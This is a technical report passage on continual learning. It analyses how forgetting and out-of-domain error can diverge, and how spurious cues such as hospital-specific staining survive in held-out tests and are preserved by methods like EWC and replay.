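The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. The subspace has a random orientation, which means that projecting a vector onto it keeps an average of n/p of its squared length. Noise adds an independent term with expected squared length nσ²/(p − n − 1). Therefore:

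E‖θₜ − v‖² = (1 − n/p) E‖θₜ₋₁ − v‖² + (n/p) ‖wₜ − v‖² + nσ²/(p − n − 1)

Applying this T times, with r = 1 − n/p, gives the expected squared distance after T domains:

E‖θ_T − v‖² = rᵀ ‖θ₀ − v‖² + (n/p) Σₜ rᵀ⁻ᵗ ‖wₜ − v‖² + [pσ²/(p − n − 1)] (1 − rᵀ), for t = 1, …, T

In the exponents, ᵀ stands for the number of domains T.

Lin and colleagues set v equal to wᵢ, the true weights of a domain in the sequence. Forgetting on that domain is its error after training on domain T minus its error after training on domain i. The derivation only requires v to be fixed, so v can also be the true weights u of an unseen domain, in which case the formula gives the out-of-domain error. This extension to u and the numerical examples that follow are this report's own calculations.

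### A worked example

Suppose there is no noise, the trained weights start at zero, and n/p = 1/2. The first domain has true weights w₁ = (1, 0) and the unseen domain has u = (0.6, 0.8), with all other coordinates zero. Each update then halves the squared distance between the trained weights and v, and adds half the squared distance between the new domain's true weights and v.

After training on the first domain, the error on that domain is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The squared distance between w₁ and u is 0.8, so the unseen error is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. The second domain can either repeat the first or have true weights (0, 1).

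| | Second domain is (1, 0) | Second domain is (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on domain 1 after domain 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error on domain 1 after domain 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Forgetting on domain 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Unseen error after domain 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unseen error after domain 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Training on the more varied sequence produces more forgetting and better transfer. Forgetting is negative in the first column because the repeated domain supplies new examples of the same relationship.

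The varied sequence transfers better here because its second domain is closer to u than its first. If u were (0.8, 0.6), the unseen error would be 0.55 for the repeated sequence and 0.75 for the varied one. If u were equally far from both domains, the two sequences would have the same unseen error, but their forgetting would still differ by 1. Variety has no benefit of its own in this formula because each domain contributes a separate term.

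The size of the updates also affects both measurements. With n/p = 1/10 instead of 1/2, forgetting in the varied sequence falls from 0.75 to 0.11, but the unseen error rises from 0.65 to 0.92, close to the error of 1 that untrained weights would have. Lin and colleagues show that forgetting approaches zero as p grows with n fixed, and they attribute this to a larger "memory". Given the same formula, another possible explanation is that each domain then changes so little of the weight vector that the model learns almost nothing, as with the invented method C.

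Lin and colleagues also found that measures on the source domains can conflict. When all domains but one are identical, forgetting is lowest if the different one comes between second place and the middle of the sequence, but the average final error is lowest if it comes first. With four domains, making the first two more alike can increase forgetting, and a small convolutional network trained on digits showed the same effect.

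The model omits important features of the hospital case. Its inputs have the same distribution in every domain, and only their relation to the label changes, whereas images from different hospitals look different. Its features are independent, so a tint cannot correlate with tumour tissue and serve as a substitute for it. The model has no hidden layers that could learn domain-invariant features, and it includes no penalty, replay or projection. The example proves that forgetting and out-of-domain error can move in opposite directions, but not that they usually do in real networks.

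### What newer theory changes

Lin and colleagues' assumption about the features is restrictive. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) criticises another analysis for a similar simplification, and finds that task order strongly affects forgetting even when no method is used to reduce it.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, allow any input data but assume that a single set of weights can fit every task perfectly. They prove that training a linear model to convergence on one task is equivalent to taking one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified objective. Each task then acts as one training example, so results about the convergence of gradient descent also apply to forgetting. If the tasks come in random order, expected forgetting after k tasks is at most proportional to 1/k^(1/4),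 regardless of the number of weights and even if no task is repeated. If the order is unfavourable, forgetting may never disappear.

Under the 2025 bound, halving the guaranteed limit on forgetting takes 16 times as many tasks. Work in 2026 improved the rate to 1/k, where k is the number of tasks, so halving the limit takes only twice as many. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) credit Dereziński and Dong with first reaching this rate for linear regression, and extend it to larger step sizes and, apart from logarithmic factors, to all smooth convex losses.

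Their main theorem bounds the expected loss on a randomly drawn task, which makes it relevant to unseen domains. If hospitals were random draws from one population, and one set of weights fitted them all, then forgetting and the expected loss at a new hospital would both approach zero as the sequence grew, so the two measurements would eventually agree. However, four hospitals are too few to rely on this limit, and the fifth may differ from them in ways that a random draw would not.

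When no single set of weights fits every domain, some forgetting is unavoidable. *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) therefore aims for a Pareto-optimal compromise, where no domain's loss can fall without another's rising. For linear regression, it shows that a learner can reach the joint-training solution one domain at a time if it stores enough information about the curvature of the earlier losses. The storage grows with the square of the number of weights but not with the number of domains. EWC keeps only the diagonal of a curvature matrix, which takes far less storage but loses the interactions between weights.

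In the worked example, this compromise would also reduce error on the unseen domain. Suppose the domains (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have plentiful, noise-free data. Sequential training then ends at (0, 1), with an average error of 1 on the source domains and an error of 0.4 on the unseen domain u = (0.6, 0.8). Joint training with equal weight on both source domains ends at (0.5, 0.5), where these errors are 0.5 and 0.1. Joint training therefore both retains more and transfers better, whereas in the comparison of two sequences, the one that retained more transferred worse.

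*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that forgetting in networks with hidden layers can become negligible for a family of tasks whose inputs cluster around perpendicular directions. The worked example still shows forgetting because its inputs overlap completely, even though its true weights are perpendicular. In a linear model, gradients are multiples of the inputs, so training on one input does not change the output for a perpendicular one.

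*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) examines how much of a model should change for each new task. It divides the weights of a linear model into a shared part and a task-specific part. "Frozen training" updates only the task-specific part after the first task, while "initialized training" starts from the previous weights and updates all of them. The paper derives a condition under which frozen training forgets less, and concludes that frozen training is better suited to tasks with similar true weights.

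He and colleagues also derive the number of trainable weights that minimises forgetting on the first of two tasks. Let a₁ and a₂ be the true shared weights of the two tasks, b₁ and b₂ their true specific weights, and n₂ the number of examples for the second task. The best number of trainable weights is

p₂ = (n₂ + 1)(ξ + √(ξη)) / (ξ − η)

where ξ = r‖b₁‖² − ‖b₂ − b₁‖² and η = r‖a₂‖² + (1 − r)‖a₂ − a₁‖² plus noise terms. Here r is the fraction of the weight space that the first task's examples left undetermined. η measures how badly the frozen part fits the second task, an error that the trainable weights have to absorb. The formula requires ξ > η > 0, so it applies only if the specific weights change little between tasks. With too few trainable weights, the model fits the frozen part's errors at the expense of the first task. With too many, training changes the specific weights so little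 that the first task gains less from the second.

Their experiments with deep networks show the same pattern, though the differences are small. Freezing reduced forgetting by 1.6 points on image tasks with overlapping classes, but increased it by 0.75 points on bird images corrupted to make the tasks less alike. In a sequence of 20 bird tasks, freezing reduced forgetting by about 4 points but raised final average accuracy by only 0.5 points, partly because the network learned each task less well.

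He and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean average performance on the tasks in the sequence, so their results do not show how many weights to train for good performance on an unseen domain. The best number for retention may not be the best for transfer. In the worked example, smaller updates reduced forgetting but increased error on the unseen domain.

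## Why held-out data from a seen domain cannot expose its cues

Real images contain many features that correlate with the label but do not define it, such as a tint that can accompany tumour tissue at one hospital. A network that relies on the tint will also do well on that hospital's held-out patches. Held-out data can reveal that a network has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a cue that works throughout the domain.

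### What a random split tests

When a developer holds out test examples at random, they come from the same distribution, P, as the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes good performance on such a split as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from P.

A larger held-out split from the same domain doesn't reveal which cues a network uses. Suppose the tint predicts the label correctly for 95% of a hospital's patches, and a network uses only the tint. On 1,000 independent held-out patches, its expected score is 95%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. On 100,000 patches, the standard error falls to about 0.07 points. The developer can be more certain of the network's accuracy, but still can't tell from the score that it comes from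 the tint.

The way a developer splits the data can greatly affect a network's test score. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks on tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive to which many hospitals contributed. The networks had to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours across six cancer types. The researchers compared an ordinary split, in which slides from the same hospital could appear in both training and test data, with one that kept all of a hospital's slides on one side. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the average AUC by 0.069, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under the ordinary split were no longer significantly detectable.

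Some of this drop may come from real differences between patients, which would make an unfamiliar hospital harder even for a network that used no cues. But Howard and colleagues' simulations suggest that hospitals are recognisable mainly by how they stain and scan their slides. In-domain accuracy in continual learning has the same weakness as accuracy on the ordinary split.

### Shortcut learning

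In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned to use the objects' location instead of their appearance.

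Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Rules that use shape, size or location all give the right answers there, so testing a network on held-out images with the same layout can't show which rule it learned. That depends on other things, such as the network's architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the location rule.

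D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In some cases, the networks differed only in the random seed used for training. A network that uses the right features would score just as well on held-out data as one that uses shortcuts, so the developer cannot tell them apart by score.

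The problem is worse if the cue gives higher accuracy than the right features. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the image, so the most accurate rule on held-out images has to use the ink. A developer who chooses the network with the best held-out score will therefore tend to choose one that uses the ink, even though there would be no ink if the network were helping to make the diagnosis.

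A formal definition of a spurious feature in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) fits the case of the ink. It divides the input into a core part z_core and a spurious part z_spur, and requires that

P(y | z_core, z_spur) ≠ P(y | z_core) during training

P(y | z_core, z_spur) = P(y | z_core) during deployment

The spurious part must therefore add information about the label y in training and none in deployment. The location of the stars and moons does not meet this condition, because shape already determines the label completely and location adds nothing, even in training. Yet the network relied on location, so a cue can mislead a network without improving its accuracy.

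*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform similarly in domain but behave differently out of domain. It concludes that, without further assumptions, in-domain validation is not a reliable way to choose a model for out-of-domain use. It also warns that high accuracy on one unseen domain can be accidental, so a good result at a fifth hospital would not guarantee one at a sixth.

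### Four kinds of feature

In continual learning, a cue may predict the label in only one domain or throughout the training sequence. Lesort (2022) classifies features by this distinction in *Continual Feature Selection*. Lesort counts a feature as predictive of a class if it correlates much more strongly with that class than with any other.

| Kind of feature | Predicts the label within one task | Across the whole training sequence | In the test set |
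|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Locally spurious | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a network has to distinguish cars from bikes. Colour is a spurious feature if all the cars in the training sequence are red and all the bikes are white, but the test set contains other colours. It is locally spurious if only the current task has that pattern and other tasks have different colours. During the current task, the developer may know only that colour separates cars from bikes in that task, because the later data have not arrived.

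Every feature in the table predicts the label within the task, so a held-out split from that task cannot distinguish them. Tests on the other source domains can expose a locally spurious feature because it fails there, and this failure will often appear as forgetting in the accuracy matrix. A spurious feature predicts the label in every source domain, so these tests do not expose it. An example would be a tint that accompanies tumours at all four source hospitals.

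Locally spurious features can also reduce accuracy when a network has forgotten nothing. Lesort showed this with class-incremental sequences of five tasks. A pretrained network supplied fixed features, and each task had its own linear classifier, which Lesort froze after training so that later training could not overwrite anything. The classifiers did well when choosing among the classes of one task, but much worse when choosing among all the classes. Choosing among more classes is harder, but a method that compares each image with the average of each class lost far less accuracy. Lesort concludes that the classifiers had selected features that were useful only within their own tasks.

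### A worked example with shape and colour

Suppose a network sorts images into two equally common classes. Shape predicts the class with 85% accuracy in every domain. Colour predicts it with 95% accuracy in each of two source domains, but red usually indicates class A in domain 1 and class B in domain 2. In a new domain, colour has no relation to the class. Janetzky and colleagues use a similar contrast between colour and shape to illustrate how continual learning methods can fail on unseen domains.

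On held-out data from either source domain, a network that has learned that domain's colour coding scores 10 points higher than one that uses shape, but it scores 35 points lower in the new domain.

Using both features would not solve the problem. If their errors are independent, only colour is right for 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25%, of the images in a source domain, and only shape is right for 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25%. Colour is therefore right about 77% of the time when the two disagree, so the most accurate rule on held-out data always follows colour.

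The table gives accuracies in per cent at the end of training on both domains, along with backward transfer in points.

| What the network uses | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Backward transfer | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Colour, with the latest coding only | 5 | 95 | −90 | 50 |
| Colour, with the right coding for each domain | 95 | 95 | 0 | 50 |

A network that replaces the old colour coding with the new one scores only 5% on domain 1, which looks like severe catastrophic forgetting. A method that stores which coding belongs to which domain restores that score to 95% and removes all the forgetting. Its final average accuracy is also 95%, compared with 85% for a network that uses shape. Yet its accuracy in an unseen domain is 50%, because neither coding applies there.

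The flip provides some evidence against colour. Any fixed colour coding is right only half the time across both source domains, so joint training would favour shape if the network couldn't tell the domains apart. But the network can often identify the domain from the image.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system where a chest X-ray was taken. The network was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Metal tokens that technicians place on patients were one clue, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

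Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. On held-out X-rays from both hospitals, ranking them by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on this held-out data, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of the same size and overall rate, varying only the rate at each hospital.

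| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC on held-out data from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better cue, performance rose on held-out data and fell on the Indiana data. The size of the fall is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The rise is much clearer, and a developer who saw only the held-out results would have chosen the network trained with the strongest cue.

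Testing each hospital separately exposes part of the problem. The network with an AUC of 0.931 on the combined data scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's, because the hospital's identity cannot help rank patients within one hospital. The accuracy matrix also records each domain separately, but usually as accuracies instead of AUCs. A network could still get about 99% accuracy at NIH by recognising the hospital and never predicting pneumonia there.

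Cues can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so recognising the department would improve a network's score even on a test using only Mount Sinai's data.

Pathology networks appear to have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten foundation models it examined strongly represented the medical centre. Biological features outweighed those of the centre in only one model, and only slightly. Classifiers that used these models' features tended to confuse cancer types with other types from the same centre. This is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that a classifier can identify the hospital, because it links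 the hospital's features to errors in diagnosis.

### When the cue keeps its meaning

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) used handwritten digits to test a colour cue that indicated the same label in both source domains. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label for 80% of images in one source domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

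Ordinary joint training on coloured images reached 87.4% accuracy in the source domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. If the two source domains are equally large, the best possible accuracy on new images from them is about 85%, so the 87.4% probably includes some memorised examples. The network trained on coloured images would still score roughly 10 points higher than the greyscale one on held-out data from the source domains.

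Training on both domains at once did not prevent this, so the order of training cannot have been the cause. Only the difference between 80% and 90% in the source data indicated that colour was unreliable. Invariance penalties, which discourage a network from using features whose relation to the label varies, depend on such differences.

### Coloured squares in a sequence of tasks

Lesort studied such cues in sequential training with SpuriousCIFAR2, a modified set of small photographs. The network had to distinguish means of transport, including horses, from other animals. Lesort added a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random position in each training image, with one colour for each class. All ten tasks used the same photographs, but each task had a new pair of colours. The final test set had no squares.

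After training on one task, a network had near-perfect accuracy on test photographs with squares and near-chance accuracy on photographs without them. A held-out split from that task would also have contained squares, so the network would have scored almost perfectly on it.

Over the ten tasks, networks sometimes learned to recognise the objects and then lost this ability. Because the results were unstable, Lesort averaged the accuracy measured after each task instead of reporting only the final value. The average stayed below 70%, while a network trained without squares reached 96.73%. Three methods from domain generalisation, adapted to use replay, did better than plain fine-tuning and ordinary replay. Two others, including the one proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, did poorly.

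The ranking changed when some of the training images had no square. When 75% or fewer of the images had squares, plain fine-tuning and replay did best. Lesort points out that every task contained the full set of photographs, so the features needed for the test were always available.

A short calculation suggests why the proportion matters. If 75% of images have squares, a network that uses only the squares is right on all of those and half of the rest, or 87.5% overall. Recognising the objects gives about 96.7%, so it scores higher on held-out data from the task. If every image has squares, using only the squares gives 100%. The two rules are equally accurate when about 93% of images have squares.

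Held-out data can therefore expose a cue if enough of the examples lack it. A developer can't count on this with hospital data, because the hospital used its own stain and scanner on every slide. But a tint is unlikely to predict tumours as perfectly as the squares predicted Lesort's classes. Lesort also cautions that the squares are too simple for SpuriousCIFAR2 to be a robustness benchmark, since features from a network pretrained on similar photographs largely solved the problem.

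Developers can test for a cue by removing it from the test images and seeing whether accuracy changes, but only if they already suspect that cue. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, tried this with a magenta patch in the corner of every image from two groups of classes. Blacking out the patch reduced the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 62.8% to 60.8%. But it raised the accuracy of a network trained sequentially with a form of replay from 60.1% to 67.6%, which suggests that the patch had interfered with this network's classifications instead of helping them. The result is hard to interpret because the black square was also new to both networks.

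### Classifiers that receive no image

In the most extreme case, a classifier can score well without using the image at all. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports this in online continual learning, where a network receives a continuous stream of examples. Online accuracy is the network's average accuracy on the next few examples, measured before it trains on them. Every test example is new to the network but comes immediately after the latest training examples.

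Hammoud and colleagues used two streams of photographs ordered by timestamp. CGLM contains landmarks in 10,788 classes, and the task in CLOC is to predict where a photograph was taken, from 713 classes. Their "blind classifier" predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On CGLM, repeating the previous label worked best, with 50% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, using the last ten labels gave 17%, compared with 2% for random guessing. Consecutive photographs often share a label, probably because people upload several pictures of the same place together.

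Real networks can exploit this pattern too. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, always on the most recent examples. They compared this method, which they called OverAdapt, with training the whole network on examples drawn evenly from all the past data. To measure retention, they tested each network at the end of training on separate examples from the whole stream.

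| Method | Online accuracy, CGLM | Retention, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Retention, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Whole network, all past data | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt scored much higher on online accuracy, although it had retained almost nothing. Here, the retention test exposed its reliance on the latest labels, because they do not help classify photographs from much earlier in the stream. In Lesort's terms, the order of the labels is a locally spurious feature.

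Hammoud and colleagues propose measuring near-future accuracy instead. They skip some examples after the latest training data and test on the ones that follow. They use the smallest gap that brings the blind classifier down to roughly chance, because a longer one would risk mixing in other changes in the data. This gap was 256 examples for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. With this correction, OverAdapt lost about 70 points on CGLM, while the method that used all past data scored about the same as before and now beat OverAdapt.

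Methods with good retention generally did well on near-future accuracy, and Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked. However, the test examples still come from the same stream. Near-future accuracy removes the cue in the order of the labels, but a network could rely on a cue within the photographs if that cue lasted longer than the gap.

Researchers have run similar checks on models that answer questions about images. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the proportion was highest on medical benchmarks. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), open models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images with 62.63% accuracy when given the full input and 53.96% when given only the text.

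These results show that a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images. They don't prove that the models ignore images when they have them, and a patient's history in the text can be legitimate evidence. *MedQA-MM* also provides 1,000 questions chosen to reduce such shortcuts, on which accuracy with only the text falls to 5.21%. Guessing would normally score far higher on multiple-choice questions, so the selection probably favoured questions that models had answered wrongly without the image.

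## How preventing forgetting can preserve the wrong features

A method for preventing forgetting preserves what a network has learned, whether or not it is worth keeping. If the tumour network learned to rely on a tint at the first hospital, such a method may keep it relying on that tint through every later update.

### Why penalties protect cues

Lesort makes this argument about penalties based on Fisher information, such as the one in EWC. When a network classifies by a cue, its predictions depend on the weights that encode the cue, so those weights get large Fisher entries. The penalty then discourages changes to those weights, even if the cue proves unreliable in later data.

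A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose that training on domain A left a network with a colour weight of 1. In domain B colour is useless, and the loss as a function of this weight is ½hθ², so training on B alone would bring the weight to zero. With the penalty, training minimises

½hθ² + ½λF(θ − 1)²

and the minimum lies at θ = λF/(h + λF). If λF is nine times h, the weight falls only to 0.9. If the network had barely used colour in domain A, and λF was one ninth of h, the weight would fall to 0.1. The penalty interferes most with the correction when the network relied most on colour.

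Lesort also questions the assumption, common in continual learning, that the loss on earlier tasks should never rise. A network that solved an earlier task with a cue may have to do worse on that task for a while before it learns a better rule. The decline can also be permanent. In the earlier example with shape and colour, a network that switches from colour to shape loses 10 points on the first domain, so its backward transfer is −10, but its accuracy in a new domain rises from 50% to 85%. Any method that keeps accuracy on the first domain at 95% prevents this switch.

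Some forgetting can therefore be useful, and Lesort suggests that resetting some weights may let a network relearn a better solution. Lesort is more favourable to replay, because training on several tasks together can correct a feature that worked in only one of them.

Lesort did not test the claim about penalties. Gu and Shi make a similar argument and included EWC in their experiment, but the magenta patch they used as a cue appeared only in the second phase of training. The experiment therefore could not show whether EWC would preserve a cue learned earlier.

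### A dataset with one true rule and three cues

*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConCon, a dataset on which a network can retain everything it has learned and still be wrong. Each computer-generated image shows four objects that vary in shape, size, material and colour. The network has to decide whether the image contains both a sphere and a small cube (the true rule, g).

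The data come in three tasks with the same two classes, so the sequence is domain-incremental. Each task t also has a confounder cₜ, a cue that separates the two classes perfectly within that task. The confounder is a blue object in task 1, a metal object in task 2 and a large object in task 3. The dataset has two variants, which differ in where the other tasks' confounders may appear. For task 1, they look like this:

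| Variant | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Satisfy g and contain a blue object, but no metal or large ones | Violate g and contain no blue, metal or large objects |
| Strict | Satisfy g and contain a blue object; metal and large ones may appear | Violate g and contain no blue object; metal and large ones may appear |

In the disjoint variant, the rule "blue or metal or large" classifies every image in all three tasks correctly, because every positive image contains one confounder and no negative image contains any. A network can build this rule by learning "blue" in task 1, then adding "metal" in task 2 and "large" in task 3. It can do so without forgetting anything or using the spheres and cubes.

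Busch and colleagues express this in logical form. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "implies", a rule r fits all the disjoint data if

g ∧ (exactly one of c₁, c₂, c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g ∨ c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃

The rule c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃ meets both conditions without mentioning g. For the strict variant, the conditions are tighter:

g ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃)

Here "blue or metal or large" fails, because a negative image in task 2 may contain a blue object. A rule that fits the strict data can differ from g only on images that satisfy g but contain no confounder, or that violate g but contain all three. If such images cannot occur, g is the only solution. Otherwise, any other solution has to include g, so it is more complicated than g alone. Busch and colleagues therefore expect a network that trains on all three tasks at once to learn g, which assumes that networks tend to find the simpler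 rule.

A network trained sequentially may solve task 1 by detecting blue objects and retain no information about spheres and cubes. When task 2 then includes blue objects in both classes, detecting blue no longer separates the classes, and the network may have no shape information from task 1 to help it learn a better rule.

### What the ConCon experiments found

Each task had 3,000 training images per class. Busch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with nine different procedures and averaged the results over five runs. They tested it on held-out images from the three tasks and on unconfounded images, whose contents depend only on g. A network trained directly on unconfounded images scored 97.0% on them, so the network can learn the rule. The table gives final accuracies in per cent for five of the nine procedures, with the first two tasks averaged. Guessing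 would score 50%.

| Training | Disjoint, tasks 1 and 2 | Disjoint, unconfounded | Strict, tasks 1 and 2 | Strict, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 56.8 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 55.4 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Replay, 100 stored images | 99.8 | 50.1 | 57.1 | 51.0 |
| Cumulative training | 100.0 | 49.9 | 88.5 | 72.6 |
| Joint training | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

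Replay on the disjoint variant is a real example of the hypothetical method A, which did very well on every source-domain measure and badly elsewhere. Replay's accuracy on the first two tasks did not fall after the network learned them, so backward transfer was zero, but it did no better than guessing on unconfounded images.

Joint training did no better on the disjoint variant, so forgetting cannot be the cause. The training data are consistent with the wrong rule. They also never include several confounders together, so they don't determine what a network should do when that happens. In a random scene of four objects, with two equally common materials and two equally common sizes, there is about an 88% chance of seeing both a metal object and a large one.

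In the strict variant, joint training reached 95.7% on unconfounded images, while fine-tuning, EWC and replay all stayed near 50%. The EWC result barely tests Lesort's argument, because EWC retained no more than fine-tuning did and so cannot have protected the cues very well.

More surprisingly, cumulative training was 23 points less accurate than joint training on unconfounded images. Cumulative training continues from the previous weights but adds each new task's data to all the earlier data, so in the last stage the network trains on exactly the same images as in joint training. Researchers often treat it as an upper bound for continual learning. Busch and colleagues call this effect insidious continual confounding, because the cues harm accuracy only when the tasks arrive in sequence.

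The early cue may not be the whole explanation. Busch and colleagues found that the cumulatively trained network had overfitted. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on its training images but only 86–91% on held-out images from the three tasks, compared with 98–99% for the jointly trained network. In this comparison, ordinary held-out data was enough to identify the worse network.

The effect also depends on the model. Busch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neuro-symbolic model, which first identifies the objects and their properties and then classifies the scene. This model scored 69.9% on unconfounded images after cumulative training and 70.8% after joint training, so keeping all the data was enough to match joint training, which it was not for the other model.

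### Bias carried forward and backward

In ConCon, every task has a cue. A developer may instead have data from one hospital with a misleading cue and several without, and want to know whether training on that hospital's data affects predictions at the others. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) measured this directly in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*.

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues divided small photographs into tasks with different classes and converted some to greyscale. In an unbiased task, half of the training images in each class were in colour. In the most biased tasks, half of the classes were 99% colour and the other half 99% greyscale, so whether an image had colour helped to predict its class. To measure a network's reliance on this cue, they took the test images that it classified correctly, switched each between colour and greyscale, and counted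 how many it then misclassified.

Lee and colleagues first trained networks on a biased task and then on an unbiased one. On the second task, these networks relied more on the colour cue than networks whose first task had been unbiased. The effect was usually larger with methods designed to reduce forgetting than with plain fine-tuning. It grew as the researchers tuned those methods to favour stability (keeping old knowledge) over plasticity (the ability to learn new tasks). With EWC, a stronger penalty and a more biased first task both made the network's internal representations of colour and greyscale images less alike. These results are much better evidence for Lesort's argument than ConCon provides.

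Forgetting can remove a cue for the same reason. In a second experiment, which was domain-incremental like the hospital sequence, networks classified faces as young or old, with gender as the cue. With plain fine-tuning, a biased first task had no visible effect on the second, but methods that preserved earlier knowledge carried the bias into the second task.

When Lee and colleagues put the biased task second, its bias affected predictions on the unbiased first task. Fine-tuning now transferred the most bias and a frozen network the least, reversing the earlier pattern, because more plastic methods let the new cue change more of the network. A third dataset, which used watermarks as the cue and added new classes at each step, showed no clear transfer of bias to earlier tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the networks' general tendency to predict the newest classes.

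A developer cannot avoid both problems by adjusting stability. More stability protects the network from learning misleading cues at later hospitals but preserves those it learned at earlier ones, and the developer usually doesn't know which hospitals have them.

In a sequence of ten tasks, a biased first task still affected predictions on the tenth, even though all the later tasks were unbiased. Accuracy on the tenth task was about the same with and without the biased start, so the accuracy matrix would not have shown the difference. When several tasks shared the same bias, their effects accumulated.

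Better retention did not always mean more bias. In another ten-task comparison, where each task had a random level of bias, switching images between colour and greyscale changed 52% of the correct answers after plain fine-tuning, 47% with EWC and 25% with replay from 2,000 stored images. Some of this difference may have little to do with the cue, since a network that has nearly forgotten a task might give different answers after any change to the image.

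Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS). It stores equal numbers of examples for each combination of class and cue, and uses them to retrain the network's last layer after the final task. Adding BGS to replay with 2,000 images reduced the share of changed answers from 25.5% to 17.6% and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.0%. On faces, it narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 37.5 to 30.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 1 point.

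BGS needs labels for the cue, so the developer has to know what the cue is. Lee and colleagues also warn that the earlier layers may remain biased. When Busch and colleagues tried BGS on ConCon, the ResNet scored about 50% on unconfounded images in both variants. In the disjoint variant, BGS cannot balance its memory because no negative image contains a confounder.

### When cues cause forgetting

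So far, better retention has accompanied greater reliance on cues, but Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*, argue that relying on cues can make forgetting worse. When new image classes keep arriving, a network that learns to recognise dogs by their legs may start to classify other animals from earlier tasks as dogs. The cue also makes the next task harder to learn, because legs do not distinguish dogs from the new animals and the network has to find different features.

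This argument applies only if the cue also appears in other tasks and is misleading there. A tint that accompanies tumours at all four hospitals would cause no forgetting.

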